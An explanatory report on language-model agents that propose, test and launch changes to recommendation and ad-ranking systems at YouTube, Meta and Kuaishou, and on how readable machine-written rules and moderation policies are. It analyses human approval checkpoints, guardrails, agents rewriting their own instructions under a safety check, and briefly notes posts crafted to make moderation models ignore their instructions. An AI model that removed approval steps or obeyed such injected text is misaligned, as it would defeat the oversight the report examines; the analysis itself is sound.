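YouTube tested the agents' changes on the watch page and then on a second surface, another part of the service that shows recommendations. The table gives each change's effect in live tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. One metric covers all of YouTube and the other covers only the surface tested.

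| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training 2 times faster again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
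| New factor in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned numbers in the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Second surface: new optimizer | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Second surface: new architecture | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

These effects are tiny. Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics, but if the first were hours watched, a gain of 0.05% would be one extra hour for every 2,000. But most improvements to a mature system are this small. The engineers compared the agents' launches with all launches on the same surface over the previous six months. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric.

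That comparison supports the modest claim that agents can produce changes as good as the ones engineers usually launch. It was not a controlled experiment, and some of the manual launches may not have been meant to raise these metrics, just as two of the agents' changes were meant to speed up training. All five authors work at Google and evaluated their own system on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or check for effects beyond the two reported metrics.

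Wang and colleagues are proudest of the new reward factor. There were about a hundred signals and combinations to consider, and engineers had often spent months on unpromising ones. Yet retuning four existing numbers in the reward did at least as well, improving the surface-level metric by 0.21%, compared with 0.17% for the new factor, though the intervals overlap. Engineers had tried for several months to find settings that improved both metrics and had failed. The agent found them in two weeks, using only live tests. Some of its advantage may therefore come more from persistent, high-volume testing than from insight.

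Wang and colleagues estimate that engineers ran between one and ten experiments a week and that the agents run on the order of 100. The language model's tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes, cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of one engineer's pay. That figure excludes the larger expense of training the candidates. Each candidate takes as much computing to train whether an engineer or an agent proposed it, so ten times as many candidates need about ten times as much computing. The paper also puts engineers' time per agent experiment at zero hours, which can only refer to setting up and running the experiments, because people still review the metrics.

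### Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent

Meta introduced the Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) on its engineering blog in March 2026. The agent works on the models that choose advertisements for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. An engineer and the agent first write a plan together. The agent draws ideas from a database of past experiments and from a research component that analyzes the current model. It estimates how much computing the plan will need and asks the engineer to confirm the approach and the computing budget.

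A typical plan has three phases. In the validation phase, the agent tests individual ideas in parallel. It then combines the promising ones to see whether they work better together. In the last phase, which Meta calls exploitation, it spends the rest of the approved budget on the strongest candidates. Training can take days, so the agent shuts itself down after starting a job, and a background system wakes it when the job ends. If a job fails, the agent consults a list of common faults and can drop or repair the job without asking anyone. It must pause or stop when spending reaches a set threshold.

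Meta's best-known claim for the agent is hard to interpret. In its post, Meta says the agent's work on six models "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches", but does not name the measure of accuracy or describe the baseline. Taken literally, this means the models became twice as accurate, which is difficult to believe of a mature advertising system. One common measure of click prediction runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, so a model that already scores 0.79 cannot double its score. ZenML, which keeps a database of language-model systems in industry, reports instead that REA doubled the average accuracy improvements. On that reading, if the usual approach cut a model's errors by 0.5%, the agent would cut them by 1%. Although Meta did not write this, it is much more plausible and fits the phrase "baseline approaches".

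Accounts also disagree about who approves the agent's changes. Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents, claims that successful improvements "get deployed without waiting for a human review cycle". But according to Meta's post, humans make "strategic decisions and final approvals". Engineers also use a checklist, which they review beforehand, to decide which systems the agent may access, and they confirm the plan and the computing budget. Claw Times also says the agent designs and runs A/B tests, which Meta's post does not mention.

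The staffing claim is also about proposals. Three engineers used REA to deliver proposals for improving eight models, which would previously have taken sixteen engineers, two per model. That is roughly the fivefold gain in output that Meta advertises. Meta does not report how many of the proposals it launched or how they affected users and advertisers.

REA can also use KernelEvolve, the agent that writes low-level code for Meta's chips. According to a second Meta post, an engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal, and KernelEvolve then searches through hundreds of versions. One result let an ads model handle over 60% more work on the same Nvidia chips. Evaluation is far easier here than in ranking, because software can compare a new version's output with that of a trusted one, bit by bit. A faster version that passes should not change which ads are chosen.

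### Approval at every stage

A later paper from Meta is much more specific about approvals. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe an agent for the same kind of work. The paper does not identify this agent with REA, but 19 of its 39 authors also appear in the credits of the REA post, so the two projects are at least closely related. An engineer can approve, change or end the work at four points:

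- after the agent proposes its ideas, when the engineer can substitute a different one
- after it plans the experiments, when the engineer confirms the list and the computing budget
- after the experiments finish, when the engineer confirms the results and the statistics
- after it writes a proposal, which the engineer revises and sends through Meta's standard review

The early checkpoints save money as well as preventing harm. An engineer who notices that the agent has written nonsensical code can stop it before a costly training run. Gao and colleagues report that the agent sometimes called functions that did not exist, abandoned good candidates because it mistook a temporary infrastructure problem for a failure of the idea, or promoted a candidate because of one lucky run. Some of its gains vanished because other engineers had improved the baseline in the meantime.

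The results are all offline. On one experimental model, the agent's best combination of changes reduced prediction error by 2.56%, and a single change to the architecture reduced it by 0.44%. Gao and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that the agent completed "multiple times" as many experiments per engineer-week as people working by hand and that reviewers accepted its proposals at a much higher rate.

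They also found that the wording of the prompt could change the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. When the prompts were stressful and competitive, Claude Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its earlier gains.

### A month without stopping for approval

Another team at Meta gave its agent far more freedom before the final review. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes the agent's work on the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. The agent kept proposing, training and evaluating changes for 31 days without waiting for anyone. Engineers could add ideas or put failed directions on a blocklist, which the agent used in its next round. People reviewed the final model and ran the live test.

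The engineers' most important contribution was the objective. An early version of the agent had tried to improve the prediction of clicks, and it duly found improvements, but they did not reliably carry over to live users. The metric gave too much credit for easy cases in which people were simply navigating to something they already had in mind. For the main campaign the engineers wrote a new formula:

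objective = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The second term measures how well the model predicts what people do after they click. The engineers gave it more weight because improvements in it had matched live results more closely in earlier experiments.

The agent tested 1,097 candidates and accepted 325. It accepted a candidate if the objective was at least 0.0005 lower than for an unchanged model trained in the same round. The objective fell by 0.0224 overall, from 0.6611 to 0.6388. It would have fallen by more than 0.16 if all 325 gains had been real and had added up. Some accepted changes never went into the final model, and others probably overlapped. The threshold was only the average difference between repeated runs of the same model, so a useless change could pass by luck. Li and colleagues caution that the 325 acceptances are only decisions made during the search.

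In the live test, the new model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points). It also made the suggestions appear more slowly, which worsened a guardrail metric that Meta tracks. The agent's objective did not include speed, so it neither discouraged the delay nor gave the agent a way to weigh it against the extra searches. Li and colleagues describe the launch as trading some speed for more engagement, a decision that people had to make.

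Several of the agent's successful changes were designs the team had never tried, based on ideas the agent found in published research. The two largest contributions were more ordinary adjustments to how strictly training treated examples in which nobody went on to engage. One of them also gave downstream engagement more weight.

### A test outside the companies

YouTube and Meta have each evaluated their own agents on their own private systems, as has Kuaishou with AgentX. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a common test. The team, from two universities in China and Singapore, chose six recommendation tasks and reproduced a strong published system for each. An agent had twelve hours and one high-end chip to improve each system, with no access to the internet or to the answers used for the final score.

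Tian and colleagues tested seven pairs of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents improved on the starting system by 16.1% on average across all tasks and pairs, and beat it in 35 of the 42 combinations.

Gains varied widely by task. The mean gain was 29.2% on three tasks in generative recommendation, a newer approach with plenty of room for improvement, and 3.1% on three click-prediction tasks, which are closer to a mature advertising system. On one task that combined search with recommendation, five of the seven pairs made the system worse, apparently because improving one function could harm the other. Gains also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of 24.4% in Anthropic's own harness and 1.4% in Terminus-2, a third-party harness.

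Tian and colleagues conclude that the agents are good at engineering but poor at invention. A language model sorted their 4,425 experiments by type, and 59.0% of them combined the predictions of several models, which is a standard way to raise a score. Another 26.2% tuned numerical settings, and 6.6% changed the training procedure. Only 8.3% altered the input features, the architecture or the objective. These shares do not measure how much each type contributed to the gains. In one run on a single task, tuning raised the validation score by 3.4%, while giving the model information about the content of each item, a rarer type of change, raised it by 6.6%.

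The researchers then compiled a library of methods from published papers and winning competition entries, and let one agent choose ideas from it. With the library, the agent's final scores were on average 13.35% higher than when it brainstormed its own ideas and picked the best. Brainstorming alone helped little, and it made the results worse on two tasks.

This experiment used only one pair, with the DeepSeek model, and a single generative task accounts for much of the gain. On the three click-prediction tasks, the library improved the agent's usual scores by about 2% on average. The experiment still suggests that the human role at YouTube of presenting the initial research idea may affect the result more than its brief mention in Wang and colleagues' paper implies.

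## What do people still decide when Kuaishou's agents run the whole cycle?

Wang and colleagues turned to agents because YouTube's engineers could test only as many ideas as they had time to code and evaluate by hand. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, automated the work for the same reason. In June 2026 its engineers described AgentX, a set of language-model agents that propose changes to the company's recommendations, write the code, run A/B tests and judge the results. People can still step in at several points, but at some of these points they see only what the agents have selected.

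### One change, from proposal to launch

The engineers' most detailed example began with a request to increase the time people spend watching Kuaishou's main feed while keeping the number of videos they are shown stable. AgentX first turns such a request into a written brief stating the objective, the parts of the system it may change, the forbidden changes and the known guardrails. If the request leaves something out, the agent uses a cautious default or lists a question to investigate.

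One agent generated five ideas and picked one as the most promising, which was to promote videos that people share, save or replay after watching. Kuaishou calls this signal post-consumption value.

A second agent audits ideas before they reach a human reviewer. It checks that each idea serves the objective and does not repeat a past experiment, and it uses a software tool to check the settings the idea would change. It shortlists at most two ideas per round, and the reviewer approves, revises, defers or rejects each one. The engineers want reviewers to spend their time choosing among sound proposals rather than repairing weak ones.

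A coding agent turned the chosen idea into a formula:

score = B × (1 + β × P)

B is the video's existing relevance score, P is its post-consumption value and β is a fixed weight. If β were 0.5, a video with P = 0.4 would get a 20% boost. The agent must put new code behind a switch that is off by default, so adding it to the production system changes nothing for users. Automated checks and a trial run test the code before the agent submits it.

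The agent that launches experiments may not create an A/B test. A person has to create the test and tell the agent the test's name. Software then checks the agent's settings against a whitelist, which stops the agent from changing unauthorized controls. The change rolls out gradually, with a minimum waiting period, and the agent's instructions require a person's explicit authorization to proceed.

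The first test was disappointing. Watch time rose by 0.021%, a gain too small to be statistically reliable, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The evaluation agent suggested that the formula was promoting clickbait along with good videos. The agents therefore tried a second version:

score = D × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

D is a new base score that favours longer viewing, β(u) depends on how active the user is, and τ is a threshold. If τ were 0.3, a video with P = 0.4 would get credit for only 0.1, and one with P = 0.2 would get none. In the second test, watch time rose by 0.071% and the guardrails held steady. The evaluation agent marked the change as ready for launch review, the company's last check before a full rollout. The engineers do not say who conducts this review, but they describe the human role in AgentX as review and decision-making, so people presumably make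 the final decision.

The table lists the control points in the cycle and the decisions that people leave to software. "Fixed code" means ordinary software that applies preset rules.

| Step | What has to be decided | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The objective and its limits | A person, with a language model filling gaps |
| Proposal | Which changes to suggest | A language model |
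| Shortlist | Which ideas the reviewer sees | A language model, helped by fixed code |
| Admission | Approve, revise, defer or reject | A person |
| Coding | How to implement the idea | A language model |
| Code checks | Whether the code is valid and matches the plan | Fixed code and a language model |
| Test set-up | Whether to create an A/B test | A person |
| Whitelist | Whether the agent may change a setting | Fixed code |
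| Gradual rollout | When to proceed | A person, after a minimum wait set in fixed code |
| A/B verdict | Keep, extend or discard | A language model, using preset statistical thresholds |
| Guardrail alarm | Whether the harm is acceptable | Fixed limits for severe harm, a person for moderate harm |
| Launch | Whether all users get the change | Launch review, presumably by people |
| Self-editing | Whether to adopt new instructions for an agent | A language model's scores, a preset margin and a safety check |

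Even the request can come from a model. In Kuaishou's life-service business, a second system studies individual users and suggests what to change. In one case, it inferred from a user's job as a driver and searches for vehicle prices that the user would be interested in car advertisements. AgentX turned such suggestions into a change in advertisement weighting, which raised revenue by 4.7% among a large group of users.

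### Three weeks in production

Kuaishou ran three copies of AgentX for three weeks on its main feed and its life-service business. The agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review and 100 went live as experiments. Ten did well enough to qualify for a full rollout, eight of them in the main feed. The engineers report that the main-feed changes increased time spent in the app by a total of 0.561%. For someone who uses the app for an hour a day, that is about 20 extra seconds.

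About 5.1% of engineers' own ideas reached a full rollout, compared with 2.7% of the agents' ideas. Kuaishou's engineers attribute the difference to people discarding their weaker ideas before proposing them, and say that AgentX is designed to trade some precision for volume. Each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. Each copy also produced 3.7 times as much gain in app time per week as an engineer did.

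The agents' eight main-feed launches also gained less, at about 0.07% each, compared with roughly 0.2% for an engineer's launch. An engineer averaged 0.08 launches a week, for a weekly gain of 0.0167%.

All these figures are Kuaishou's own. The comparison treats a copy of AgentX as equivalent to an engineer, but it favours the software by leaving out the time people spent reviewing its ideas, setting up its tests and authorizing its rollouts. Kuaishou also does not explain how it measured the human success rate.

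### What the pass rate measures

The engineers' breakdown of the 268 rejected ideas suggests that the admission stage is a less strict test of quality than its 28% pass rate would make it seem.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Another experiment or system already held the setting | 64.7% |
| The necessary data about users or items was unavailable | 14.5% |
| The idea broke a fixed constraint or exceeded the agents' abilities | 7.5% |
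| A switch that the idea depended on was off | 6.4% |
| The idea overlapped with an earlier experiment | 5.2% |
| The hypothesis was weak, a guardrail was at risk or no effect was likely | 1.2% |
| The idea was technically infeasible | 0.6% |

Most ideas failed because of a parameter conflict, which is unrelated to whether the idea was good. Only the 1.2% category, about three ideas, clearly required someone or something to judge an idea's likely value or harm. Kuaishou's engineers propose checking for conflicts before the agents start brainstorming. If that had kept all the conflicting ideas out of the pool, the pass rate would have been about 53%, even with the same review decisions on the remaining ideas.

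The 1.2% may also be too low. The engineers put each rejected idea in only one category, checking the categories in a fixed order that started with parameter conflicts and left weak hypotheses and guardrail risks almost to the end. An idea that would have harmed users and also needed a setting already in use would count only as a parameter conflict.

The pass rate rose from 15% to 45% over the three weeks, which the engineers credit to the agents' accumulated experience. The agents may have produced better ideas or learned to avoid occupied settings, but more lenient reviewing would also have raised the rate.

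A separate study of AgentX is better evidence that review can stop a change that tested well. The agents combined methods from published research into new ranking models and sent 22 of them to live tests. Five had positive results, but only two passed launch review. The engineers do not say why the other three failed.

*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, an agent that adjusts shopping recommendations over successive live tests. Experts can block a strategy that endangers the system, but they do not modify strategies and are not supposed to judge their benefits. *SR-Agent* (2026) places human verification after software has replayed a candidate on past traffic and before the A/B test, which is later than AgentX's admission gate.

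### Failures that leave no error message

An AgentX agent once invented a data field with a plausible name, something like "author live cpm boost". Such mistakes are hard to catch because the code can still compile and run while reading meaningless data. The agents must now look up every field in the system's records before using it.

An agent can also write a correct scoring rule but fail to register it with the software that serves the feed. The rule then never runs, so an A/B test would compare two identical feeds, and the agents might record a good idea as a failure. AgentX therefore checks separately that the agent has changed all the necessary files. The opposite mistake is to leave a new rule switched on by default, which could expose users to it before anyone has reviewed it.

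A language model might misread or invent the result of an offline experiment, so AgentX uses fixed code to extract accuracy figures from the training logs. Fixed code also counts the votes of the panel of models that assesses each proposal. The engineers accept that language models will sometimes make bad judgments, but they want every objective fact to come from fixed code.

They also do not let AgentX record an offline gain unless it has verified what caused it. Before training, an agent must state why a change should help and which measurements would confirm the explanation. After training, a model compares each step of the explanation with the logs. If any step is wrong or unclear, the gain does not count.

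One experiment added to a ranking model a gate that multiplied each input x by tanh(Vx), where V is a set of learned weights. AUC, a common measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0.5 to 1, rose by 0.0003. But the logs showed that the gate was barely active. V's starting values were so small that tanh(Vx) was close to zero, which blocked both the input and the signal the gate needed to learn. AgentX did not record the gain. The agent then changed the formula to x × (1 + tanh(Vx)), which leaves x almost unchanged when Vx is small. AUC rose by 0.0022, and the evidence supported every step of the explanation.

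The engineers made this rule because a gain nobody can explain might be luck, and could mislead later experiments if the agents treated it as knowledge. Their caution looks justified. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentX-Model, a successor to the part of AgentX that researches new models. When the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, its AUC varied with a standard deviation of between 0.001 and 0.0022, depending on the business setting. If the gate experiment was similarly noisy, the first gain could easily have been chance, and even the second could have been partly luck. As a further safeguard, AgentX requires a lesson to have support from at least two independent runs and to survive an agent's attempt to refute it.

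The agents separated causes less carefully in the live test of post-consumption value. Their second formula changed the base score, the weight and the treatment of low values at once, so the test could not show which change had helped. The new base score directly favoured longer viewing and might account for the whole gain. The evaluation agent still saved the lesson that post-consumption value works better with all three changes.

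### Human help lowers the score

AgentX scores the quality of each piece of generated code on eight components. Manual intervention carries a weight of 18%, and code loses all of it after a single intervention. Otherwise perfect code would therefore score 82% if an engineer stepped in once. Code that got the worst possible marks on both measures of C++ syntax, but needed no human help, would score 88%.

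The engineers' reason is that AgentX is meant to complete the cycle with as little human help as possible, so if a person has to finish the work, the agent has failed. This is a sensible way to measure whether a coding agent can work alone. But the score counts an engineer who repairs a broken function the same as one who notices that the code would treat some users badly. A manager trying to maximize the score would have a reason to discourage both kinds of intervention.

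The penalty applies only at the coding stage, so a reviewer who rejects an idea at the admission gate does not lower the score. When AgentX edits its coding agent's instructions, it uses a different score with five components, none of which penalizes human help.

### Guardrails that mostly prompt a review

AgentX automatically blocks an experiment only if it severely harms a guardrail. If the harm is moderate, AgentX sends the case to a person, and some metrics are only monitored. A change that does moderate harm can still go ahead through an exception review if its benefits are large enough.

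Kuaishou's engineers chose this design to keep random noise from blocking good changes. If an experiment had 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A system that treated every alarm as a veto would therefore reject most harmless changes. AgentX reduces the problem by giving each line of business its own guardrails and combining several objectives into one score based on lifetime value.

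The combined score also settles some trade-offs before a reviewer sees them. Gains in other metrics can offset a fall in one, so much depends on how many minutes of viewing the formula treats as worth one lost user. Harm that has little effect on lifetime value may barely change the score. The rules are stricter for experiments that run on both of Kuaishou's apps. Under the monitoring agent's instructions, a guardrail violation on either app blocks a decision to keep the change.

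Jiang and colleagues call the guardrails in A/B Agent hard constraints, and the system discards proposals that models predict will violate them. After a live test, however, the agent treats harm to a guardrail as a penalty and weighs it against gains in the main metric. The agent's second strategy had slightly negative results on all four guardrails, and the agent went on to refine it.

The fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for the experts' version, though the confidence intervals overlap. The paper reports gains on all four guardrails, but every interval includes zero. The interval for watch time, for example, runs from −0.08% to +0.23%, which gives no sign of serious harm but does not establish an improvement.

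### Agents that edit their own instructions

AgentX can also rewrite the instructions of its own agents. It changes one agent at a time:

1. Software collects records of past sessions, including what people asked for and what they later added.
2. A language model diagnoses what the agent did badly, such as proposing ideas without evidence.
3. Another model edits the agent's instructions.
4. The old and new versions carry out the same tasks, and a model scores both.
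5. The new version replaces the old one if its score is higher by a set margin and the edit passes a safety check.

The safety check tests whether an edit preserves the agent's data formats, the limits on its tools and the constraints that require human review. Without it, an edit that removed an approval step could pass if the scoring model did not flag it. The engineers keep the rest of the system fixed so they can attribute a change in the score to the edit. They acknowledge that this is slower than letting agents edit themselves freely, but one overly broad change could corrupt many later experiments.

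Over five rounds, the idea-generating agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. Its new instructions required it to restate any requirement for human review, cite its evidence and record the ideas it had rejected. These edits should make proposals easier to review, but the replay test did not measure whether the resulting ideas worked better with users. Each round also used new tasks and criteria, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

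The scoring model can be wrong. In one coding test, it misdiagnosed a failure and prompted an edit that lowered the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. AgentX rejected the edit, and the engineers take this as evidence that the system relies on comparing versions rather than on a perfect evaluator. But a model also produces the scores being compared, so the comparison can't catch a harmful edit that the model mistakenly scores higher. This is less of a risk in coding, where the model can compare the agent's work with code that people have already approved.

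In the AgentX procedure, an edit that meets both conditions goes into production without a person's approval. In the stricter AgentX-Model, Yang and colleagues require a person to approve changes to the model-building agent's tools and instructions before the agent uses them in production, and to review the lessons it proposes to remember. The agent that proposes these changes cannot alter the evidence, the acceptance rules or the choice of test cases. In one trial, a human-approved revision raised the share of plans with all the required elements from 37.5% to 95%. The trial reused the 40 inputs whose earlier failures had prompted the revision, so the improvement may be smaller on new work.

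People also noticed a problem that AUC, the agents' main accuracy measure, could not detect. One of AgentX-Model's new ranking models had a higher AUC than the existing model, but a business review found that its predictions were too high in live use. AUC measures only whether a model puts items in the right order, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. After this feedback, the agents found a correction that reduced the error on stored data by about 23%. On that data, however, the model's predictions were too low, so the result does not show that the agents fixed the problem people saw in live use.

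## Can people read the rules a machine has written?

A reviewer at Kuaishou or Meta who approves an agent's change needs to understand what the change does. How hard that is depends largely on the form of the rule. It may be a line of code written by an agent, a policy in ordinary English that a language model applies, or millions of weights that were set by training and that nobody wrote.

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm. The company may keep it secret. The reader may lack the skill to read code. Or the algorithm may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access could not follow it, because training finds weights that fit the data, whether or not they match any reason a person would give. Publishing the algorithm removes the secrecy, and experts can help readers who lack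 the skill, but neither makes a complex algorithm much easier to understand.

### YouTube's new line of code

YouTube's agent multiplied the old reward formula, (factorA + factorB) × exprC, by a new factor. Wang and colleagues also print the definition of that factor, with some of its contents left out. In ordinary notation, it is:

factor_new = max(f, 1 − max(0, s) / d)

Here, s is the signal the agent chose, d is a number that scales it, and f is a floor. The paper omits all three, and the names in the old formula are placeholders. If the logs contain no value for s, the code uses 0.

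A programmer can still work out much of what the formula does. If d is positive and f lies between 0 and 1, the factor equals 1 when s is 0, falls linearly as s rises, and stops falling at f. It can never exceed 1, so the agent's change can only lower the reward. Because the factor multiplies the whole formula, it reduces every part of the old reward.

The formula also helps to interpret the signal s, which the paper describes as indicating whether the user is actively engaging with content. If s rose with engagement, the formula would penalise engagement, so s probably measures something like inactivity. Nobody could have inferred this from the description alone.

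The following numbers are invented. Suppose factorA is the number of minutes watched, factorB is a survey score and exprC is 0.5. The signal s is the number of minutes without a tap or scroll, d is 60 and f is 0.2.

| Session | Minutes watched | Survey score | Old reward | Idle minutes | New factor | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive viewer | 20 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Distracted viewer | 20 | 4 | 12 | 15 | 0.75 | 9 |
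| Sleeping viewer | 60 | 0 | 30 | 54 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Sleeping viewer, no idle record | 60 | 0 | 30 | missing | 1 | 30 |

The old formula counted an hour of videos playing to someone asleep two and a half times as much as an attentive viewer's session, while the new one counts it half as much. In the third row, the idle time would give a factor of 0.1, so the floor applies. The last row shows a problem that a careful reviewer might catch. If some devices did not record idle time, their sleeping viewers would still earn the full reward.

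Without the omitted values, an outsider can read the direction of the change but not its strength. With a floor of 0.95, the sleeping viewer's session would earn 28.5 and the change would achieve very little. The signal might be a simple count, as in the example, or another neural network's prediction of boredom. If it were a prediction, the line would still be easy to read, but most of the rule would be inside that other network.

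Publishing the signal's name would not necessarily tell people what the signal does. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Files that a third party posted online contain a list of addresses that the agent may not visit. The list is called a "safety blocklist", but it includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

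The line also does not show how the new factor would affect viewers. The ranking model might show fewer long videos late at night, or more videos that make people tap the screen. Either could fit the formula, and the gain of about 0.05% in the main metric of YouTube's live test does not distinguish between them.

A reader also cannot tell from the code why this factor won. Engineers can read the brief explanation that the agent must attach to every proposal, but the agent writes it before the test. The reasoning may also rest on weak evidence. One of the agent's hypotheses, that shared videos yield more watch time, was based on comparing the average watch times of shared and unshared videos. But people may simply share the videos they have already watched to the end.

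Even so, the code is easier to read than a neural network. Wang and colleagues had the agents change around ten lines at a time in a model definition of around a thousand, which is about as much as an engineer typically changes. YouTube's engineers can see the names and numbers that the paper omits, so they can check the arithmetic, question the treatment of missing data and remove the factor if it does harm. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula to a neural network partly because the formula is easier to read and check.

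### Policies that a model interprets

Moderation policies are easier for most people to read, since companies write them in ordinary language. Platforms used to give these policies to human moderators and can now give them to a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a written policy and a post and returns a label with an explanation. A platform can change what it removes by editing a sentence in the policy, without training a new model.

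A policy that prohibits "posts that mock a person's appearance" is easy to understand, but it does not settle whether to remove a post in which a user teases an old friend about his new haircut. Human moderators would also have to interpret the phrase, but they could discuss the case and agree on an answer. A language model's answer depends on both the policy and the model's learned weights, and a reader can see only the policy.

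In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a written policy cannot reliably govern a model's behaviour. They point out that the platform's policy is only one layer in what some researchers call a prompt stack. The model's developer also supplies instructions, which take priority over the platform's, so someone who reads the whole policy may still miss an instruction that overrides it. A post can also contain text designed to make the model ignore its instructions. The paper reports no experiments.

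Evidence from other systems supports their concern. When YouTube's engineers gave their agent the same past experiments sorted by date instead of score, its average normalised loss worsened from −0.84 to 0.06, although the intervals overlapped. At Meta, stressful prompts improved Claude Sonnet 4.0's performance but worsened GPT-5's. Both results come from agents that improve ranking models, so they do not show how many moderation decisions would change if a platform reworded its policy. But a platform still has good reason to test its policy again whenever it changes the model, because the same text may then work as a different rule.

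A good average score does not remove the need for such tests. *PAM* (2025) reports F1 scores for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard on seven safety benchmarks. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The average was 0.81, but scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.93. The benchmarks differ in content and in what they count as harmful, so a platform can't assume that the model will apply its own policy as well as the average suggests.

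Part of the rule may also be in the software around the model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes tests of several models on the policy of Bluesky, a social network. For each post, one of the models, shieldstral, received the full policy ten times, each with a question about a different type of harm. If all ten scores were below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it got the label with the highest score. A post whose highest score was 0.52 would therefore get a harm label, but raising the threshold to 0.6 would make it count as safe without any change to the policy.

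The same study used Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms. The model applies that list by default, and the researchers had to override it through a separate setting. A platform that forgot this step could publish its own policy while its software applied Meta's list.

Explanations can help someone who wants to appeal. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that can write out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict, citing the categories the content violates. Its developers intend this for policy review and audits. A moderator can check whether the cited category exists and whether the post contains what the model describes. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict. If the stated reason for flagging a post is an insult, a better check is to delete the insult and see whether the verdict changes.

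X discloses much less about the instructions it uses. Its language model, Grok, can attach labels such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop" to posts. Bekavac and Mayer studied the code that X released in September 2025 and found no definitions of these labels and no prompts. The code stores each post's labels and reuses them in later decisions about the post. An auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label.

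A program can both write a policy and apply it. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that starts from a short human description of a subject, searches the web, turns what it finds into rules and arranges them in an indexed document. When models used these policies to moderate content, the policies were competitive with expert-written sections in several subject areas. The comparison did not test whether users or human moderators would find the machine's version clear or fair.

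### Feeds that users describe

Users can now write such instructions themselves. *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”*, an article on the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, describes YouTube's Custom Feeds, which use Google's Gemini models to build a feed from a user's description. Someone might ask for 30- to 40-minute podcasts for the commute. The feed appears separately from the normal home page, and YouTube has so far offered it only in the United States. Spotify has a similar feature, while Instagram and TikTok mostly let people choose how much they see of particular topics.

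The person who wrote the request knows exactly what it says but has only limited insight into the result. They can easily check that a podcast lasts 35 minutes, but they cannot tell why YouTube picked it instead of a thousand others, because the company controls the recommendation system and treats the request as one signal among several.

HotNews.ro also doubts that people will ask for what they actually want to watch. Someone may request long sociology essays, come home tired and switch back to the ordinary feed, which would let YouTube claim that people prefer its choices. A detailed request also gives the company more personal information without making the algorithm any easier to understand.

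### Weights that nobody wrote

Learned weights are much harder to read than code or instructions. The gated architecture that YouTube's agent proposed takes only a few short lines of code, but they create two layers that each turn 128 values into 32 and together have more than 8,000 learned weights. An engineer can see from the code that one layer will scale the output of the other, but would have to study the trained model to find out which values that scaling suppresses, and for whom.

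X went much further in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk had promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, with monthly updates and notes. In the description published with the code, X claimed to have eliminated all hand-engineered features and "most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, now learns what is relevant from each user's past likes, replies and shares.

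Some hand-written rules remained, and outsiders could read them. The system drops posts that are too old, come from blocked accounts or contain words the user has muted. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. The description lists fifteen predicted reactions, from likes to reports, and shows that blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights in the final score. Readers could also learn that the neural network's predictions for one post do not depend on which other posts the system is considering.

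But the description did not give the weights' values, so a reader could not calculate how much a report lowered a post's ranking. John Thickstun told Engadget that he considered this release unfit for real auditing. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, likewise questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity when Grok's role in ranking is unknown.

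In a later release in May, X (2026) added a small trained version of its ranking model and a program that runs it from start to finish. Researchers could enter an invented user history and see which posts ranked highest. But the small model has only two layers, and its rankings may not match those that users see. The release also included software for detecting spam and placing advertisements.

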